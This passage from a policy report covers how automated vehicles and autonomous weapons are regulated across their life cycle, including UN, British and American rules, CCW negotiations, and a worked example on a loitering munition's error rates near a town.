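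The government must monitor whether authorised cars meet its safety principles and publish a report every year. It can demand information, fine companies, order them to correct problems, and restrict, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Companies commit a crime if they withhold relevant safety information or give false information. These rules are more forceful than Britain's current rules for medical AI, and they let the regulator act directly if a car gets worse after an update.

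Most of this has not yet been tested in practice. In June 2025 the government said it would implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

### Makers' objections and how regulators have responded

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers in the United States, supported adopting the global regulation but objected to much of the January draft. It argued that there is no agreed measure of a "competent and careful" driver and that no car can be guaranteed never to cause a collision. It also argued that extensive paperwork could take up engineers' time and slow improvements, and it doubted that any government has the expertise to assess safety cases in the depth proposed in the draft.

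The Alliance's members also worry about disclosure. A safety case reveals design choices, test methods and information about suppliers, and American plaintiffs could demand the documents in court. The Alliance asked for confidentiality agreements, redacted public versions and limits on using internal safety analyses as admissions in lawsuits.

Redaction can go too far, though. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in Missouri. Tesla told the government that driver assistance was on, but its report was redacted. A regulator can still investigate with the full report, but other drivers and independent researchers learn much less from the redacted version.

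The Alliance wants NHTSA to rely on audits and monitoring after launch instead of approval before it, but it also wants less reporting after launch. It objected that a requirement to report injuries needing "medical attention" could cover someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy, and asked for the thresholds NHTSA already uses. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but a regulator that gives up approval before sale needs reports of minor incidents as early warnings.

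NHTSA had already conceded part of the argument about measurement in January 2025, when it wrote, in a passage the Alliance quotes, that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards "do not yet exist". The UN forum kept the comparison with a human driver anyway and is trying to clarify it through guidance. GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* describes a text submitted to the forum's November 2026 session. The text covers the evidence manufacturers should provide and is meant to make authorities apply the rules consistently.

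Britain has raised the possibility of approving a driving system separately from the car, so that a supplier wouldn't have to pay for a full assessment of every model that uses it. Officials noted that this could leave legal responsibility unclear and tempt companies to withhold information from each other. CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, expects the common rules to narrow the gap between type approval and self-certification (*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework*, 2026).

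For now, the United States is relying on voluntary guidance. In July 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on possible chapters about safety cases, safety management, remote assistance and monitoring, with a deadline a year later. This approach does more to ease manufacturers' worries about cost and litigation than to settle what happens when one of them ignores the guidance.

### Did the rules come from aviation?

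Aviation regulators have long treated approval as the start of a continuing duty. Under the system of continuing airworthiness, operators maintain each aircraft to required standards, companies report failures, and authorities issue binding repair orders. An airline that misses an order's deadline can't legally fly the aircraft. Tesla car owners, by contrast, could decline part of the Autopilot remedy.

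Safety management systems and the reporting of "occurrences" were standard in aviation well before the UN forum drafted its rules for automated cars, so aviation likely had some influence on them. But the resemblance doesn't establish that the drafters copied continuing airworthiness, because railways and other hazardous industries use similar methods, and the Alliance points out that the UN requirements overlap heavily with existing engineering standards.

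The link to aviation is clearer in Britain. The law commissions whose 2022 report led to the Automated Vehicles Act drew on aviation's practice of investigating accidents without assigning blame, and the Act's incident inspectors work on the same principle.

Airline pilots take simulator tests throughout their careers. Neither Britain nor the UN has copied this for drivers, who can use an assistance system for ten years without anyone testing whether they still react in time.

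## Autonomous weapons: legal review before use or control throughout

Unlike regulators of cars and medical devices, who check products that companies make for other people, a government that reviews a new weapon examines something its own forces want, and no outside authority has to approve the result. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

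Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military target. They assess how the state expects to use the weapon and do not have to foresee every misuse. States don't have to publish their reviews, so outsiders rarely learn what the reviewers tested or what limits they set. Additional Protocol I, which requires these reviews, does not bind states that have not joined it, such as Turkey and the United States, although the Pentagon has reviewed weapons under its own policy since 1974.

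Legal review is harder for an autonomous weapon, which identifies, selects and attacks targets without a person's intervention. Reviewers of a rifle can leave the choice of target to the soldier, but reviewers of an autonomous weapon also have to judge how its software will choose among targets that nobody has seen yet.

### What the American directive requires

The Pentagon added its own approval requirement for autonomous weapons in 2012 with Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development begins. The weapon must pass a second review before forces field it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research.

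Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected don't need these senior reviews. Neither do some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

Under the directive, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials told a UN expert group in 2018 that this means people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. A commander could therefore send a weapon to attack any tank in a given area without seeing the tank it hits.

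Whoever authorises or operates the weapon must still follow the law of war, the rules of engagement and the weapon's safety rules. But the directive sets no maximum delay between the decision and the strike, and it does not require anyone to watch a video feed or approve each target. This flexibility is deliberate because a ship's missile defence and a drone over a town need different kinds of supervision. It also makes it hard to show that a particular level of judgment was inappropriate. The requirement for "effective" oversight in the EU's AI Act creates the same difficulty.

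The 2023 text still appears to be in force. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July that the definitions need an update because the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement about what an autonomous weapon is. The definition determines which weapons go to the senior officials.

### From points of contact to a draft text

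The rival idea, human control throughout a weapon's life cycle, developed in UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* dates the first mandate for these talks to 2013. After three years of informal meetings, states set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

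In 2018 the group's chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, set out the points at which people interact with a weapon system. They are political direction before development; research, testing and certification; deployment, training and command; use, including the power to abort an attack; and assessment afterwards.

The map moved the discussion beyond whether somebody presses a button. But it could support either the conclusion that people must exercise control at every point or the opposite one, that strong control at some points can make up for weak control elsewhere.

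The 11 guiding principles that states endorsed in 2019 left open whether legal review before use is enough or human control must continue throughout. Ten of them came from the 2018 talks. The one added in 2019 allowed human-machine interaction to take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life cycle, as long as it ensured that any use complied with international law. Other principles kept people responsible throughout the life cycle and restated the duty of legal review. None identified a stage at which human judgment was essential.

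Later drafts were more specific. The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the use of these weapons and across their life cycle.

| Stage | What the December 2025 draft asked of states |
|---|---|
| Study, development or purchase | Review the weapon's legality |
| Testing | Evaluate it, including in realistic simulations of its operating environment |
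| Training | Teach commanders and operators its capabilities and limits, and reduce automation bias |
| Use | Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks; make sure the system can be deactivated in time |
| Modification | Review changes that significantly affect targeting or expected effects |
| After an incident | Investigate and report possible violations, and act on them |

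Most of these measures were things states "should" do. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign organizations, told the group in *Box IV* (2026) that it wanted the draft's life-cycle section to become legally binding.

The chair also moved human control from the draft's section on existing law to its section on duties specific to these weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. This makes it easier for a state to argue that human control is a proposal it may reject rather than an existing legal requirement.

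### What states agreed in 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The agreed definition covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by the person operating the system. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a meeting the following week, the chair says the report also includes a requirement for control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk at various stages of the life cycle, and measures on responsibility.

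Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. To secure agreement, the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters, explaining that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted the text as a basis for further work.

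Hours before the adoption, according to another United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate accepted the report on the understanding that it creates no new legal duties, that each state conducts legal reviews according to its own obligations, and that nothing in it requires constant direct human control at every phase of use. States could therefore endorse the same wording on control while disagreeing about what an officer launching a weapon must do.

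The definition may also complicate legal review before use. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon. The current wording, "operating together", is looser. In a military network, one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may strike, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the definition could bring sensors and analytical software under Article 36 because they can contribute to an attack. Even if reviewers examined every component, they could not examine every possible combination in advance.

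When the CCW's members met in November to decide what to do with the report, Austria, Brazil, Mexico and others wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. But the CCW works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the states opposed. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. States will decide afterwards whether to make it legally binding.

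### Can control in design replace control in use?

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegations in 2025 whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise control beforehand.

Australia gave one of the fullest arguments for control before use in a 2019 paper describing a "system of control". In this system, people narrow what the weapon can do at each stage, through design, legal review, testing, training and rules of engagement, and a commander then decides to use it within those limits. Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to choose its forms and methods.

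Speed is one argument for relying on legal review before use. A sailor who had to approve each shot at a group of incoming missiles might not finish before they arrived. Jamming can also cut the link between a weapon and its operator, and a weapon that needs approval for every strike would then be useless. A person at the controls may also add little, since even experienced radiologists follow bad suggestions from software, and they work under less time pressure than a sailor facing a missile attack.

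The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, accepts that control in design is necessary but denies that it can replace judgment about a particular attack. Its strongest argument comes from the rule of proportionality, which makes an attack unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A programmer working two years before a war can estimate how large an explosion will be, but can't know how much military advantage destroying one tank will bring on a given afternoon, or who will be standing beside it.

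The ICRC wants limits on where, when and against what a weapon operates, so that the commander's judgment still applies when the weapon strikes. It does not insist that a person approve every shot by every system. In August 2026 it also asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the others to military objectives "by nature" (ICRC, 2026). A tank is military by nature, but a civilian lorry becomes a military target only if an army uses it, for instance to carry ammunition, and software may not be able to detect such use.

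Both sides can cite an accident in March 2003, when an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. The British military inquiry found that the classification criteria, which were set in advance, covered missiles from around the world and were too broad for the threat in Iraq. It also found that the battery's crew, who did not correct the error in time, had trained to react quickly and trust the system.

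The case for control in design is therefore strongest where the setting is almost as predictable as the test range, as when a ship defends itself on an empty sea. It is much weaker for a weapon that searches for targets where civilians live.

### A munition approved for the desert and used near a town

Suppose an army approves a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area and dives into a target when it detects one, for use against tanks. In desert tests, it recognises 90% of the tanks in view and misidentifies one in 200 civilian vehicles as a tank. A year later, a unit wants to use it on the edge of a town. Here is what it might detect there in an hour, even if its accuracy stays the same.

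| | Desert | Edge of town |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks in view | 10 | 2 |
| Civilian vehicles in view | 4 | 400 |
| Tanks correctly recognised | 9 | 1.8 |
| Civilian vehicles mistaken for tanks | 0.02 | 2 |
| Share of identified "tanks" that are tanks | 99.8% | 47% |

As with the medical test in two clinics, the new setting alone makes the results worse, and the munition would be slightly more likely to strike a civilian vehicle than a tank. Trees, buildings and unfamiliar vehicles would probably also make the munition less accurate.

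Even a correct identification isn't enough, because civilians may arrive later. Suppose the commander sees two real tanks on live video, with no civilians nearby. If civilians arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, the chance that at least one arrives within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt).

| Time since the commander looked | Civilians arrive once every 50 hours, on average | Civilians arrive once every 30 minutes, on average |
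|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.2% | 15% |
| 30 minutes | 1% | 63% |
| 2 hours | 4% | 98% |

The commander's judgment remains valid for hours in the desert, but near the town it may be out of date before the munition strikes. The December draft suggests a limit on flight time, which would limit how long after that judgment the strike could occur.

The two positions would lead the army to check different things.

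| Moment | If control in design can suffice | If each attack needs human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Before fielding | Reviewers check the munition's legality and its results in the desert | The same |
| Before the move to town | Reviewers decide whether the approval covers the new setting; the army may test again or change the rules of engagement | The same |
| Before launch | The commander confirms that the mission falls within the approved limits and that nothing known about the area makes it unlawful | The commander also assesses who is in the area now, weighs the likely harm to them, and sets a time and area short enough for that assessment to hold |
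| In flight | Nobody has to watch if the munition stays within its limits | Someone watches and can cancel the attack, unless the limits are tight enough to make this unnecessary |
| Afterwards | The army investigates suspected violations and corrects the munition or the rules | The same, and it also examines the commander's judgment |

Supporters of control in design can fairly reply that their system should stop the mistake at the second step. Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, calls for a new approval if the intended operating environment differs substantially from the one officials approved. This works only if the unit recognises the town as a new environment and reports it. Nobody has altered the munition, and officers in battle may see the town as only a few more kilometres of the same front.

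A duty to judge each attack gives the army another chance to catch the problem, because the commander has to look at the town. The commander needs recent information and time to consider it. If enemy jamming has cut the video, the commander may have to hold fire and accept the military disadvantage.

Whether the new UN text applies could depend on how the commander defines the target. Before adoption, the chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. A munition that could choose any tank in the area would fall within the definition, but one that could attack only a column of tanks that officers had already identified might not.

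### When the software changes after review

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons but does not specify when an update makes an existing weapon new. Since 2006, the ICRC has advised states to also review modified weapons if the change alters their function. American policy requires further testing after changes, including regression tests, which check that new software hasn't broken existing functions. Substantial changes to algorithms, missions or targets can require another review by senior officials.

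The UN's December draft would have had states review changes with a "significant impact" on targeting or expected effects. By September the chair had settled on "material" as the threshold throughout the text, because he thought words like "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" still needs interpretation, since if an army retrains the tank-seeking munition every two weeks as the enemy changes its camouflage, small changes could add up without any one of them seeming material.

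The December draft has no equivalent of the American change plans for medical devices, but it addresses weapons that learn during a mission by asking states to ensure that a system can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. Turkey understands the corresponding passage in the September text to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters a person has authorised.

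### Military policies that cover the whole life cycle

The Pentagon adopted life-cycle language before the UN group agreed on its text. Its 2020 ethical principles for AI call for testing and assurance of systems, within their defined uses, across their "entire life-cycles". In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI that repeats the idea, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Under the declaration, states should also use monitoring or similar processes to make sure that critical safety features have not deteriorated in systems that keep learning. Britain's Ministry of Defence also takes a life-cycle approach in its 2024 directive on dependable AI, JSP 936.

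Australia has worked on both approaches. It described its system of control, then organised expert meetings on how to review autonomous weapons and submitted a paper about them to the UN group in 2024. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists the paper.

The life-cycle language in the American principles and the 2023 declaration mainly covers whether a system keeps working as intended. An army could follow both documents closely, retest its munition after every update, and still launch it over a town without anyone having checked what was below.
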